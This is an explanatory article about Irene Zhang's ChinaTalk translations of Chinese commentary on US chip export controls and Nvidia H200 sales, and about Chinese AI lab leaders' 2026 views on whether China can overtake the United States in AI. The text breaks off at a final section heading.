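# Irene Zhang's ChinaTalk translations and analysis of Chinese debate on AI competition and safety

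## Who Irene Zhang is and how her translations are made

Irene Zhang is a Chinese-Canadian writer, editor and translator whose work on Chinese technology appears in ChinaTalk, an English-language newsletter and podcast about China, technology and US-China relations. She translates and explains Chinese press commentary, government documents and industry reporting. Much of this material concerns artificial intelligence (AI), the chips it runs on, and the American export controls that limit which of them China may buy.

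Jordan Schneider publishes ChinaTalk and hosts its podcast. In *What is ChinaTalk?*, he counts more than 35,000 free subscribers and says the readers include White House staff, agency officials, congressional aides and investors. He also sells advertising and sponsored content on that page, so the description is partly a sales pitch. It is still a fair guide to the audience for the translations, who are people who make or follow American policy on China.

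According to *Irene Zhang*, a profile by the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada (APF Canada), Zhang earned a bachelor's degree in history and English at Oxford. She then worked at the foundation as a junior research scholar, handling data from China, Taiwan and Hong Kong, and held a fellowship at the Asian American Journalists Association in the summer of 2022. China Books Review's profile, also titled *Irene Zhang*, describes her as a master's candidate in Chinese politics at Stanford, from Vancouver. The name is common, but these are the same person, because both profiles mention the foundation and APF Canada's also lists her as ChinaTalk's editor. Neither profile is dated. The latest ChinaTalk piece she is known to have signed is from December 2025, and her current post is unclear.

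### The work that carries her name

Five ChinaTalk pieces are certainly hers, in whole or in part:

- 7 February 2023: *Elite China Reacts to Export Controls*, with Nicholas Welch. Translated excerpts from the *People's Daily*, an industry blogger, the business magazine *Caijing* and a chip analyst.
- 18 September 2023: *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls*, with Jordan Schneider. An edited podcast conversation with two semiconductor analysts, Dylan Patel and Doug O'Laughlin, about a new phone chip that Huawei designed and SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, produced. It is not a translation, and the opinions in it are not Chinese ones.
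- 15 February 2024: *Does NVIDIA Have a Future in China?* A translation of one long article by He Yiran, a reporter at the independent technology outlet FunTalk, about Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips.
- 9 September 2025: *China's New AI Plan*. Zhang's own comparison of the Chinese and American governments' AI plans, with translated passages.
- December 2025: ChinaTalk's *H200s Sale*. A team piece in which Zhang added the links and signed a note.

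Zhang may well have produced more pieces than those credited to her. ChinaTalk's *Sitemap* (2025) and its 2026 counterpart list hundreds of titles without authors, and some look like her kind of work. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, about the early 2026 quarrel between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War, follows the same pattern of translated commentary, but nothing links it to Zhang. Readers' comments suggest that two other ChinaTalk pieces are not hers. One comment thanks "Jordan" for *China Responds to Chip Export Controls*, a roundup from October 2022, and another congratulates "Nick" on *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*. It is safest to credit all of these pieces to ChinaTalk.

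Other people's words can also be misattributed to Zhang. *China's New AI Plan* circulates with a despairing opening paragraph that the writer Claire Berlinski wrote when she recommended the piece. In it, she hopes that human-level AI proves impossible, because neither government grasps the danger.

### What the chips do and who may buy them

Developers use AI chips to train models and to run the finished models for users, which is called inference. Training a large model can take tens of thousands of chips, while weaker chips are often enough for inference. "Compute" means the computing power used for both. The distinction between training and inference matters when a Chinese writer calls domestic chips good enough. When the staff of Wu Xiaobo Channel, one of the outlets in the December 2025 piece, said this, they meant good enough for most inference.

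The United States began its broad restrictions in October 2022. Gregory C. Allen (2023), an American analyst of AI policy, wrote that Washington designed them "to cripple China's future progress in AI technology". The main steps since then are these:

- 7 October 2022: The US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips and chipmaking tools. The rules ran to more than 100 pages, by the count of Schneider (2022), in *New Tech Export Controls with Kevin Wolf*.
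- March 2023: Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the equipment in chip factories, announced related controls, according to CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War*.
- October 2023: Washington closed off the A800 and H800, chips that Nvidia had made to fit the first rules. Nvidia designed weaker ones for China, among them the H20. In the article that Zhang translated, He Yiran put their computing power at about a fifth of that of the H100, Nvidia's flagship at the time.
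- April 2025: The US banned the H20 as well, as Miller, Heim and Schneider recount in *H20s to China + 15% with Chris Miller and Lennart Heim* (2025).
- July and August 2025: President Trump let H20 sales resume, and the US government took 15% of the revenue. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over an alleged "kill switch" and then pressed Chinese firms to cut their orders, according to ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* (2025).
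- October 2025: The US suspended a new rule that would have extended its restrictions to many more Chinese companies. In exchange, China suspended new limits on exports of rare earths for a year.
- 8 December 2025: Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a full-strength chip one generation behind the newest, with 25% going to the US government.
- 7 January 2026: The Information's *China Halts Nvidia H200 Chips* (2026) carried news that Beijing had stopped the H200 from its side.

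Since the summer of 2025, a Chinese company that wants Nvidia chips has had to satisfy both the American and Chinese governments. Commentary had mostly reacted to American decisions, but since then it has also discussed what Beijing should allow.

### From a Chinese article to an English excerpt

The December 2025 piece is the best example of the method because ChinaTalk described its process in it. The day after Trump's announcement, Bloomberg asked the Chinese foreign ministry for a response. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied in two sentences, using one to say that China had noticed the reports, so anyone who wanted to know more had to go to the Chinese press.

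ChinaTalk chose four commentaries, each for a different point about China's reliance on foreign chips, and introduced each outlet before quoting it. Xinzhi Observatory belongs to Guancha, a Shanghai news site that ChinaTalk places at the nationalistic end of the Chinese press, with "a penchant for virality", so its commentary is best read with some skepticism. DeepTech is the Chinese brand of *MIT Technology Review*. Wu Xiaobo Channel is the personal media business of a finance writer who once worked for Xinhua, the state news agency. The introduction to Tencent Technology names the writer, Su Yang, but doesn't mention that its owner, Tencent, is a large buyer of AI chips (He Yiran had reported on its tests of Nvidia's chips for China). That interest matters when Su describes what Nvidia's Chinese customers want.

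ChatGPT 5.1 Thinking, an OpenAI model, then translated the excerpts, and the ChinaTalk team checked the results by hand for accuracy and fluency. Ellipses mark where text was cut. Zhang had also used AI in her September 2025 piece, where Anthropic's model Claude laid out the Chinese and English text side by side.

Her signed note in the H200 piece is a small example of what this process can catch and miss. Xinzhi Observatory had quoted a "former Council on Foreign Relations official" from an interview with the *Financial Times*. Zhang's note usefully identifies him as Chris McGuire, a past guest on the podcast, but does not correct the label. It looks garbled, because ChinaTalk's review of 2025 describes McGuire as a former National Security Council official. His words were also translated from English into Chinese and back, so unless somebody checked the interview, the quotation may not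 be quite what he said.

Checking the English against the Chinese will not reveal mistakes in the original. Two excerpts about the H200 chip give different figures, though both may be translated perfectly. In one, Xinzhi Observatory rates the H200 at more than six times the H20 for work on large models. In the other, Su Yang gives 1,979 trillion operations a second against 148, a ratio of about thirteen. Su's comparison is probably uneven because Nvidia's headline figure for the H200 assumes the chip skips zeros in the data, which doubles the count, and the H20 figure does not. Halving the larger number reduces the ratio to 6.7, in line with the other excerpt.

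Zhang's 2024 translation also gives the life of a graphics card as "around one to two weeks", when such cards run for years. The mistake was either He Yiran's or arose in translation, and a reader with only the English cannot tell which. In the 2023 piece, Zhang and Welch convert 73 million yuan to $14.45 million in a bracketed note, but at the exchange rate of the time it was nearer $11 million. Zhang dates the Chinese AI plan to 28 August 2025, but the State Council (2025), China's cabinet, released it on 26 August, according to the source note on Georgetown University's translation. Zhang's own count of 34 days between the American plan and the Chinese one also fits the 26th. None of these errors changes an argument, but they suggest checking any important number against the original. The older ones come from well before ChinaTalk's note about ChatGPT, so a language model is not the only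 possible source of errors.

A model makes a translation smoother, so errors are harder to notice than in a clumsy human translation, which often shows where the translator struggled. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), a translated conference transcript, expands the abbreviation FDE as "front-end engineering", which reads naturally but is wrong. It is unclear whether a person or a model translated it. A reader commenting at ChinaTalk pointed out that the speaker must have meant a forward deployed engineer, someone a software company sends to work inside a customer's business.

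Political terms are a different problem because they may have no single right translation. *Anquan*, for example, can mean either "safety" or "security", so a translator has to choose. In *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* (Webster and Loke), Graham Webster of Stanford's DigiChina project collected specialists' readings of a leadership meeting on AI. Some contributors used their own translations of the same passages, and Webster footnoted the substantive differences.

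Readers can also mistake the translator for the author. Schneider once posted a Twitter thread on export controls that was mostly a translation of posts by @lidangzzz, a technology influencer and entrepreneur in the United States. He then had to explain, in ChinaTalk's *Export Controls, Xi's S&T Dreams, and "Technological Vassaldom"*, that the first dozen tweets were not his analysis. The later pieces make this confusion much less likely because they introduce the source outlets and include signed comments in brackets.

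### What each kind of source can show

Official statements are the easiest sources to attribute. Zhang and Welch explain that articles in the *People's Daily* under the pen name Zhongsheng, a play on "voice of China", signal the central leadership's position on world affairs. State Council plans and readouts, the official summaries of leaders' meetings, also signal the leadership's position. An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk thought one readout from April 2025 worth close study because Xi Jinping rarely comments directly on AI. But officials draft these texts for effect, so what they leave out is evidence of what the state wants to say in public. In her piece on the AI plan, Zhang notes that the drafters never mention defence or the military, but warns that the Chinese army almost certainly has plans for AI anyway.

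Official English versions of Chinese statements need a separate check. ChinaTalk's October 2022 roundup quoted China's semiconductor trade association using the association's own English version. In *China's Chip Industry Dismayed by Multilateral Export Controls* (March 2023), guest writer Emily Jin found some "creative translation" in the association's English version of its statement on the Dutch and Japanese controls.

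Press and social-media commentary contains far more disagreement, though the limits on it change. In October 2022 ChinaTalk found that independent commentators wrote quite frankly about the damage the new rules could do, and it saw no special policing of negative comments. By February 2023 the subject had become sensitive. Zhang and Welch translated a post by Wu Zihao, a former employee of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, that attacked overconfidence in the Chinese chip industry. The post disappeared from WeChat and other platforms within a day. A translator who saves such a post preserves an opinion that a later search would miss, but nobody can count the posts that writers decided not to publish. The pressure has not eased. Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025) reports Xi's call for stronger long-term governance of online life.

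Wu's public career continued after the deletion. A former TSMC engineer of the same name, almost certainly the same man, appears in the H200 piece as a chip company's chief executive, giving Xinzhi Observatory his forecast for domestic chips. He now has a commercial stake in the subject, as do many of the people Chinese technology reporters quote. When sources are anonymous, as Zhang warns they largely are in He Yiran's article, readers cannot tell what stake they have.

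Selection is the bigger weakness. Four commentaries can show that a view exists and how its holders argue for it, but not how many people hold it. ChinaTalk's remark that most Chinese opinion on the H200 sale fell between excitement and wariness is an informed impression rather than a count. The writers it translates also follow chips for a living, whereas most of the young Chinese interviewed in a popular video that ChinaTalk recalled in 2022 had no idea what a semiconductor was.

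Leaders of AI labs know things that commentators can only guess at, such as how much compute their own teams have, but they speak with investors, recruits, customers and regulators listening. Any company that offers the public a generative AI service in China must file with the internet regulator, which, according to ChinaTalk, wants to be sure that the model will not produce the wrong answers about Taiwan or Tiananmen. Executives of these companies are therefore unlikely to criticise the government on stage. The conference behind the 2026 transcript also had a commercial side, since one of its hosts was Zhipu, a lab that had just listed its shares and whose main customers are state bodies. DeepSeek, the Chinese lab best known abroad, was not there. An influencer's account published the Chinese transcript, which ran to about forty pages, and ChinaTalk cut the discussion by half.

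## What Chinese officials and commentators say about chip export controls

Chinese officials have objected to the American chip controls in much the same words since 2022, but the debate among commentators has changed. At first they argued about how badly the controls would hurt China. By the end of 2025 they were arguing about whether China should want Nvidia's best chips back. Most of the commentators ChinaTalk translated thought it should, at least for now. Beijing's decisions in 2026 came closer to refusing the chips.

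### October 2022: official protest and trade advice

The first reaction to the export controls was quieter than might be expected. A Communist Party congress opened nine days after the rules came out, and ChinaTalk thought nobody in China had an interest in advertising a setback that week. It warned that the calm might not last, noting that foreign companies raised concerns about forced labour in Xinjiang in September 2020 but mass anger online did not follow until April 2021.

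Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, accused Washington of "overstretching" the concept of national security and abusing export controls to hobble Chinese companies. The China Semiconductor Industry Association made the same objection more mildly, adding that uncertainty would damage trust between chip companies around the world. Both emphasized the harm to the global economy and said little about the harm to China. That argument was sensible for an audience of foreign governments and suppliers, but it is poor evidence of how much damage officials privately expected. Mao used the "overstretching" phrase again on 12 November 2026 when asked about a Chinese university that had reportedly bought several H200s, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026).

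The trade press was more practical. A popular WeChat account on semiconductors advised Chinese factories to go back to older generations of chips, which they could make with Chinese machines. It said they should also buy Chinese equipment even where American equipment was still legal, because Chinese toolmakers could only improve if factories used their products. It called the American equipment a "honey trap". In effect, the account was admitting that the newest chips were out of reach for the time being.

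Hu Xijin, the former editor of the nationalist newspaper *Global Times*, played down the controls, saying that America was running out of moves and China should keep developing. Larry Lang, a Hong Kong-based economist, went further. He wrote that America had beaten Japan's chip industry in 1985 because it held 55% of the world market, and that China now held 73%, so the market would defeat the technology this time. Among the top commenters, one replied that by this logic China should already lead in every field, and another asked whether the professor was joking.

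### 2023 and 2024: how to live with the controls

By February 2023, Japan and the Netherlands were preparing to join the US chip export controls, and Washington had reportedly stopped licensing sales to Huawei. The *People's Daily* column that Zhang and Welch translated still argued confidently that the US and Chinese economies could not decouple and that China's home market and broad industrial base would protect it.

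Wu Zihao, a former TSMC employee whose post soon disappeared from WeChat, thought overconfidence was the danger. Chinese factories could already make 14-nanometre and even 7-nanometre chips, but only with foreign machines. He expected them to need at least five years to reach 28 nanometres using only Chinese machines. That estimate excluded lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon, where Chinese equipment was weakest. An all-Chinese industry in 2030 would therefore be further behind than the 2023 industry, which used both Chinese and foreign machines. Wu blamed "wolf-warrior thinking", a common name for combative nationalism, and wanted China to keep quiet until it was strong enough to strike.

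The other two excerpts were less dramatic. Reporters at *Caijing* judged Huawei's phone and computer businesses the most exposed, since they still needed American chips. Its network equipment mostly used 28-nanometre chips, which the company had stockpiled. The judgement on phones was soon out of date, because by that September Huawei was selling one with a chip made by SMIC. Gu Wenjun, a chip analyst, accepted that China had to retaliate somehow but warned it against cutting itself off "in a fit of rage". He proposed subsidies for friendly foreign firms that did enough of their manufacturing in China, and lawful penalties for hostile ones.

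A year later, the discussion focused on the weakened chips that Nvidia had designed for China. In the FunTalk article that Zhang translated, He Yiran wrote that Alibaba and Tencent had tested the chips and found them "severely downgraded" and poor value. Nvidia also used to replace broken cards with new ones, but could no longer do so for the banned models. Adapting software to a chip is expensive, so companies had good reason to avoid a supplier that Washington might cut off at its next review.

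Huawei's Ascend chips were the main alternative. Baidu, the search company, had ordered 1,600 Ascend 910B chips in August 2023 for 450 million yuan, or 281,250 yuan each (about $39,000 at the time), unless the total also covered servers. FunTalk put the chip's performance at nearly 80% of that of Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, so Baidu seems to have paid a high price for a supply that the US government couldn't cut off.

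Baidu's order was small by the standards of model training, as He acknowledged, and Zhang compared it with the 150,000 H100s that Microsoft had reportedly ordered in 2023. But He still saw the order as evidence of a deliberate plan, not merely a response to the ban, because Baidu placed it two months before Washington cut off access to Nvidia's remaining high-end chips. This is not very convincing, because the first controls had already been in force for ten months when Baidu ordered.

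Dislike of the weakened chips did not keep customers away for long either. According to a Wu Xiaobo Channel commentary on the H200, several large companies had reportedly ordered 16 billion yuan's worth of H20s by early 2025. The companies may have thought the chips were poor, but they evidently could not get enough of anything better.

### December 2025: whether to want the H200

When Washington offered China the H200, a full-strength chip, the foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun said only that China had noted the reports and favours mutual benefit through cooperation with the United States. ChinaTalk called this "extremely understated". *To Buy or Not to Buy?*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, interpreted his response more positively, comparing it with the commerce ministry's reaction when Washington allowed H20 sales to China again that summer. The ministry had told Washington to abandon "zero-sum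 thinking" and complained about its treatment of Huawei. Guo's statement was friendlier, but it did not commit Beijing to anything.

Of the four commentaries ChinaTalk chose, Su Yang's for Tencent Technology covers customer demand in the most detail. The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which Blackwell has since replaced. An unnamed industry analyst told Su that Chinese customers had built their models to run on Hopper chips, and that moving to Blackwell would mean redoing much of the underlying software. ChinaTalk infers in its introduction that Chinese demand for Hopper could stay higher for some time even if Washington allowed Blackwell sales. Su priced an H200 at $30,000 to $40,000 and expected Nvidia's gross margin on it to approach or exceed 80%, because the company didn't have to pay to weaken the chip.

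Su's thirteenfold gap between the H200 and the H20 is less reliable, because it probably rests on performance figures counted differently for each chip. His figures for lower-precision arithmetic, 3,958 against 296, seem to have the same flaw. Six or seven times is a safer estimate. *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, from MERICS, a German research institute on China, puts the H200 at more than six times the H20, as Xinzhi Observatory did.

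Xinzhi Observatory was more concerned with strategy. It wanted Chinese companies to train models on the H200 now and use the gains to help domestic chipmakers improve. ChinaTalk thought this reflected the mainstream view that the deal was a temporary compromise and would not slow the effort to build a Chinese supply chain.

Wu Zihao, by then running a chip company, put shipments of Ascend chips at between 500,000 and a million, and said every other Chinese maker shipped fewer than 100,000. Most went to *xinchuang*, the state programme that replaces foreign technology in government offices and state firms, where Nvidia cannot sell. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, needed at least four million chips. Cambricon, a well-known Chinese designer, expected to ship 150,000 in 2026, less than 4% of that. Chinese chipmakers therefore had little cloud business to lose to Nvidia's H200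 in the short run. Wu feared that dependence on Nvidia might become impossible to reverse in the long run. Xinzhi's writers called this view representative but thought it left out the gains to labs such as DeepSeek.

DeepTech's writer was much less worried. Two years of reversals had taught Chinese companies that Washington could revoke its permission "with a single tweet", the writer argued, so they would keep moving to domestic chips whatever Nvidia was allowed to sell. The piece quotes a Morgan Stanley estimate that China met 34% of its own demand for AI chips in 2024 and would meet 82% by 2027. ChinaTalk rightly warned that the writer is "very bullish". China's self-sufficiency rate would rise if imports fell, even if its factories made no more chips, so it doesn't show whether companies will have enough.

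The staff of Wu Xiaobo Channel expected the H200 to displace few Chinese chips from inference, which by their figures accounted for 57.6% of the accelerator cards in Chinese data centres in 2024. Competing with Nvidia was harder in training, which accounted for 33%, because of CUDA, the software that developers use to program Nvidia's chips. The staff thought Chinese equivalents needed another two or three years to catch up. Manufacturing was also a problem, as only about 20% of SMIC's 7-nanometre chips were reportedly usable, compared with 60% of the Nvidia chips that TSMC makes.

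They concluded that Nvidia had come back too late, comparing it to one half of a long-separated couple. They also predicted that companies might turn their unfilled H20 orders into H200 orders in 2026, which suggests that some demand for Nvidia's chips remained.

Su doesn't discuss domestic chips in the passage ChinaTalk chose. The other three all accept buying some foreign chips while China builds its own, but they disagree about whether the buying will undermine that effort. DeepTech and Wu Xiaobo Channel thought Chinese customers were already in the habit of buying domestic chips. Wu Zihao was less sure, and investors may have shared his doubts, because shares in the Chinese chipmakers Cambricon and Hygon fell on the news. However, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, accounted for more than half of Cambricon's orders, so at least one Chinese designer had a large private customer outside *xinchuang*.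 Still, half of the 70,000 to 80,000 chips Cambricon shipped in 2025 is tiny compared with four million.

### Had Chinese labs had the best chips all along?

Xinzhi also claimed that 99% of Chinese AI companies had been stuck with H20s or domestic chips, while Nvidia sold its best chips through special channels to a few Chinese cloud companies, which rented them to the leading labs. This was supposedly legal because the United States had banned only direct sales to Chinese enterprises. ChinaTalk was wary of the outlet but called this part "revealing" and repeated the substance in its introduction.

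The legal argument is almost certainly wrong. The American rules restrict exports of advanced chips to China, and a Chinese cloud company is a Chinese buyer like any other. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) shows that Alibaba and Tencent, which run two of the country's largest clouds, needed Washington's approval to buy even the H200. Other Chinese testimony from the same month is also hard to reconcile with the argument. Su quotes Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, as saying that the company's share of the mainland market was zero. A Chinese cloud company's representative told the magazine *Caixin*, in an interview summarised by Geopolitechs, that cloud firms had paid a premium even for the H20, which would be odd if the uncut chips were on sale through another channel.

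Xinzhi may still have been right that the top labs were using better chips than the rules intended. A lab could rent chips in a data centre outside China and use them over the internet, without anyone exporting them to the mainland. Xinzhi expected Washington to keep tolerating such rentals, perhaps even for Blackwell chips. But in November 2026 the Chinese commerce ministry protested against new American limits on remote access, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted.

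### The opponents ChinaTalk left out

All four of ChinaTalk's commentaries sit near the middle of the argument. Wang and Delach, in *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a survey for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, read more state media and found much more resistance. The case for buying was simple: China lacked the compute to train the largest models. Against it, they found writers who feared another sudden cut-off, lost sales for Chinese chipmakers, hidden "backdoors" in Nvidia's hardware and deeper dependence on CUDA. *Economic Daily*, a state newspaper, argued that one relaxation could not repair the distrust that erratic American policy had caused. Security gets only a passing mention in ChinaTalk's excerpts, though Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia over it only months before. (One detail in the survey needs care. It cites a *People's Daily* interview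 from July 2025 on the limits of the "H200", which almost certainly means the H20, the chip then approved for China.)

Unlike ChinaTalk's selection, the Geopolitechs survey includes an outright opponent of buying Nvidia's chips. Xiang Ligang, a prominent technology commentator, said that China neither trusted nor needed them, and that some of its computing centres were partly idle. He predicted that Beijing might let in "only a tiny amount". The survey also includes Hu Xijin, who played down the controls in 2022 but was now suspicious of their removal, which he called an American "strategy in plain sight" to keep China dependent. He was still willing to accept limited purchases if they helped China develop its own technology.

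The surveys overlap, so the same opinion can appear twice. Geopolitechs quotes an unnamed semiconductor consultant whose figures for Ascend, Cambricon and cloud demand match Wu Zihao's exactly. The consultant is probably Wu, or somebody repeating him, and should not count as a separate source. Xiang's claim that there was no shortage also conflicts with what cloud companies said in the same survey. One of them said plainly that China lacked compute for training large models.

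### What Beijing did

Geopolitechs also reported that by December 2025 two government bodies had called in Alibaba and other companies to ask how many H200s they needed. It said officials regarded any purchases as a stopgap and were considering tying each company's quota to the number of Chinese chips it bought. They planned to share the decision privately, which helps explain why so much of what followed reached the public through anonymous sources.

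After the stop in early January 2026, Beijing approved about 400,000 H200s for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent later that month, according to MERICS. Orders were slow to follow. Wang and Delach attribute part of the delay to Washington, where the State Department was pressing for tighter terms by February. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the American official responsible for export controls, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" so far.

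By then Beijing was loosening slightly, with a plan to let leading AI companies buy a limited number of Nvidia H200s, possibly under 200,000 in total. Each company had to explain how many it wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) saw an attempt to ease a training bottleneck without giving up on self-sufficiency. ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 chips each. Washington had cleared each company for up to 100,000, but Beijing wanted them to keep the rest outside the mainland, sources told the *Financial Times* in a story carried by Deccan Chronicle as *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

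Many of the chips got only as far as Hong Kong, which has its own customs border. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two people who said about 600,000 were waiting there by early November. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, which show $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October, enough to buy at most 80,000 H200s at Su Yang's prices. Either Nvidia had not booked most of the stockpile as sales to China, or the estimate is too high. In either case, Xiang Ligang's forecast has been much more accurate than Wu Xiaobo Channel's idea of a rush of orders in 2026.

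On 17 November Colette Kress, who became Nvidia's interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) noted that Nvidia's new management was markedly more cautious about China than Huang had been, though Beijing's refusal to admit the chips would be reason enough to stop sending them. When a reporter asked for the foreign ministry's view the next day, Guo Jiakun replied that China had already explained its position on American chip exports many times, according to Yicai's *英伟达停止向中国供应H200芯片，外交部回应* (2026).

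## What leaders of Chinese AI labs say about competing with the United States

The companies that wanted H200s include several of China's leading AI developers, and the people who run their research disagree about whether China can overtake the United States. Some of them discussed it in Beijing on 10 January 2026 at AGI-Next, a conference that Tsinghua University and Zhipu hosted. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most mental work.)

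ChinaTalk's translation of the event has no byline, only "we've translated" in the introduction, so Zhang may or may not have worked on it. It belongs beside her work because it comes from the same small team and uses the same kind of bracketed notes. She also follows these companies. In *Kimi and Xi*, a July 2026 ChinaTalk podcast transcript that lists her as a staff writer, she compares how Zhipu and its rivals make money.

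ChinaTalk's abridged version comes from a Chinese transcript by the influencer account Cyber Zen Heart. Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Zhipu, and Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, each gave a talk. Both then joined a panel with Yao Shunyu, who had recently moved from OpenAI to Tencent, and Yang Qiang, a computer scientist at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Li Guangmi moderated.

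### Could a Chinese company lead in three to five years?

Li put this question to the panel last, and asked what it would take.

Yao thought the probability "actually quite high" because Chinese teams copy a discovery very quickly once somebody has made it, and often improve on it in particular areas, as they have with electric cars. But he attached conditions. China has plenty of electricity and builds infrastructure well, but it still needs advanced lithography machines and good software for its own chips. Its AI companies need business customers who will pay, at home or abroad, and more of its researchers would have to take big risks. Chinese labs readily work on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, because others have shown that it works. They are more hesitant about long-term memory, where nobody knows what will work.

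That last condition undercuts much of the optimism. Fast copying explains how China could stay close behind the leader, but not how it would get ahead, and Yao admitted that leading a new paradigm "may be the core issue". Earlier in the panel, when Li asked him which company was most likely to lead the next big change of method if one came in 2027, he chose OpenAI.

Yao's point about business customers explains why even a small gap could be expensive. Most people use a chatbot as a better search engine and can't tell the best model from the second best, but at work they can. He imagined an employee with ten tasks a day, of which a top model could do eight or nine and a weaker one five or six. Nobody knows in advance which tasks the weaker model will fail, so somebody has to watch it closely. Many Americans will therefore pay $200 a month for the best model when a slightly worse one costs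 $50 or $20.

Lin put the chance at 20% and called even that very optimistic. He said American compute might be 10 to 100 times "ours", but he was more worried about how each side used it. OpenAI and others put a huge amount of compute into research on the next generation of models, while his team used most of its compute just to deliver what it had already promised.

Lin did see some advantage in having few chips, because it forces a lab to fit its algorithms closely to its hardware, which a better-supplied lab has little reason to do. He hoped this might lead engineers to design models and chips together, though he had already missed one chance to do so. In 2021 Alibaba's chip team, which needed three years to produce a new chip, asked him whether models would still be Transformers, the design behind most current language models, by the time it was ready. Lin replied that he didn't know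 whether he would still be at Alibaba. Models were still Transformers in 2026, and he regretted not pushing the chip team harder.

Yao and Lin may disagree less than they seem to. Yao never gave a number, and someone could reasonably call 20% "quite high" for a country that is behind in both chips and research.

Tang gave no number either, but his talk had been the gloomiest. He thought the gap with America "might still be widening", because most American models are closed. Some people had concluded that China was overtaking America because Chinese labs release many open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but that comparison leaves out the closed models. On the panel he was more hopeful, mainly because younger researchers were willing to take risks. He also wanted labs to measure how much intelligence they gained for each unit of investment. A lab might increase its training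 data from 30 terabytes to 100 and get very little for the money, which would give an advantage to whoever found a cheaper method.

Yang Qiang compared AI to the internet, which began in the United States before China produced world-leading applications such as WeChat. He expected Chinese companies to do best with consumers. Business customers would take longer because many are reluctant to pay, but he thought Chinese firms could learn from Palantir, an American company that adapts software to each client's operations. His forecast is about applications and could come true even if the strongest models remained American.

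### A second translation of the panel

Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* is a separate English version in which the speakers come across slightly differently. Yao is "very optimistic" and thinks Chinese leadership "highly likely", where ChinaTalk has "fairly optimistic" and "quite high". Tang sounds less worried in Geopolitechs' version, which quotes him as saying that the gap "may not have narrowed". That could mean it stayed the same. In ChinaTalk's version, he says first that the gap might be widening and then that it hasn't narrowed as people imagined, so Geopolitechs may have quoted only the milder point.

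The translations also differ at the beginning of Lin's answer. In ChinaTalk's, he calls Li's question "dangerous" and says that speakers at such an event aren't supposed to pour cold water on everything. Geopolitechs has only "Tough question". ChinaTalk's version is much more informative because it shows that Lin felt some pressure to be cheerful and gave a low number anyway.

Some figures also differ between ChinaTalk and Geopolitechs. Tang recalled a time when companies had ten thousand graphics chips and a university had one or none. ChinaTalk calls this a ten-thousand-fold difference, which fits the numbers, while Geopolitechs calls it a thousandfold. In ChinaTalk's version, Tang warns against spending "one or two billion" for little return, and Geopolitechs adds "dollars". If he meant yuan, the sum was about a seventh as large.

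The Geopolitechs text often reads like a tidy paraphrase, although Geopolitechs calls it a full transcript. ChinaTalk's version keeps more of the hesitation and gives the Chinese for many difficult phrases, so it is probably the more accurate record of what people said. Geopolitechs is still useful because it includes passages that ChinaTalk cut, such as one in which Li asked Lin whether the growing compute gap frightened him. Lin said that people in this field need "a strong heart", and that he could accept not being the best in the world if his models were useful.

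### What the speakers stood to gain

Tang's pessimism did him fairly little harm, even though his company had just gone public in Hong Kong, because he was describing all of China's labs and not Zhipu in particular. Stressing how far behind those labs are also gives a speaker grounds to ask for resources. Tang said the government might be able to give people like Lin more time for real innovation, and Li closed the panel by calling for more capital and compute for China's AGI industry.

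Lin may also have aimed his complaint about delivery work at Alibaba, which decided how much compute his researchers got. Yao had the opposite incentive. He was making his first public appearance for Tencent, which had a reputation for being slow in AI, and saying that China was going to lose would have made it hard to recruit. In June he dismissed concerns about Tencent's position and called AI a "long-term game" (Deng, 2026, *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’*).

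Tencent's chairman, Pony Ma, was blunter. He told shareholders in May that a year earlier the company thought it had boarded the ship, only to find that the ship leaked (杨, 2026, *马化腾与广东省委书记黄坤明座谈，腾讯首席 AI 科学家姚顺雨露面*). These leaders also speak to an audience of officials. The same article describes Yao sitting beside Ma in October when Guangdong's Communist Party secretary visited Tencent's headquarters.

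None of this makes the remarks insincere, but a speaker's job matters, and two of the jobs have changed. Yao is still Tencent's chief AI scientist, and since July he has also run a department that combines its language and multimodal models, according to 中国基金报's *54岁的马化腾旁边坐着28岁的姚顺雨，一个27岁创办腾讯，一个27岁入职* (2026). Lin would now be giving his 20% estimate as a founder with his own investors. He left Alibaba in March, two months after joking that he had once doubted he would stay. 凤凰网's *千问前负责人另起炉灶，腾讯、高榕押注下一代智能体* (2026) connects his departure with doubts inside Alibaba about open-source release, which he had championed. He now runs Pragmatik Labs, a Shanghai start-up working on AI agents for software and physical machines. *Qwen lead starts Pragmatik Labs with Shanghai state money* (Dina, 2026) reports that its backers include Tencent and a state fund.

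### The gap in 2026

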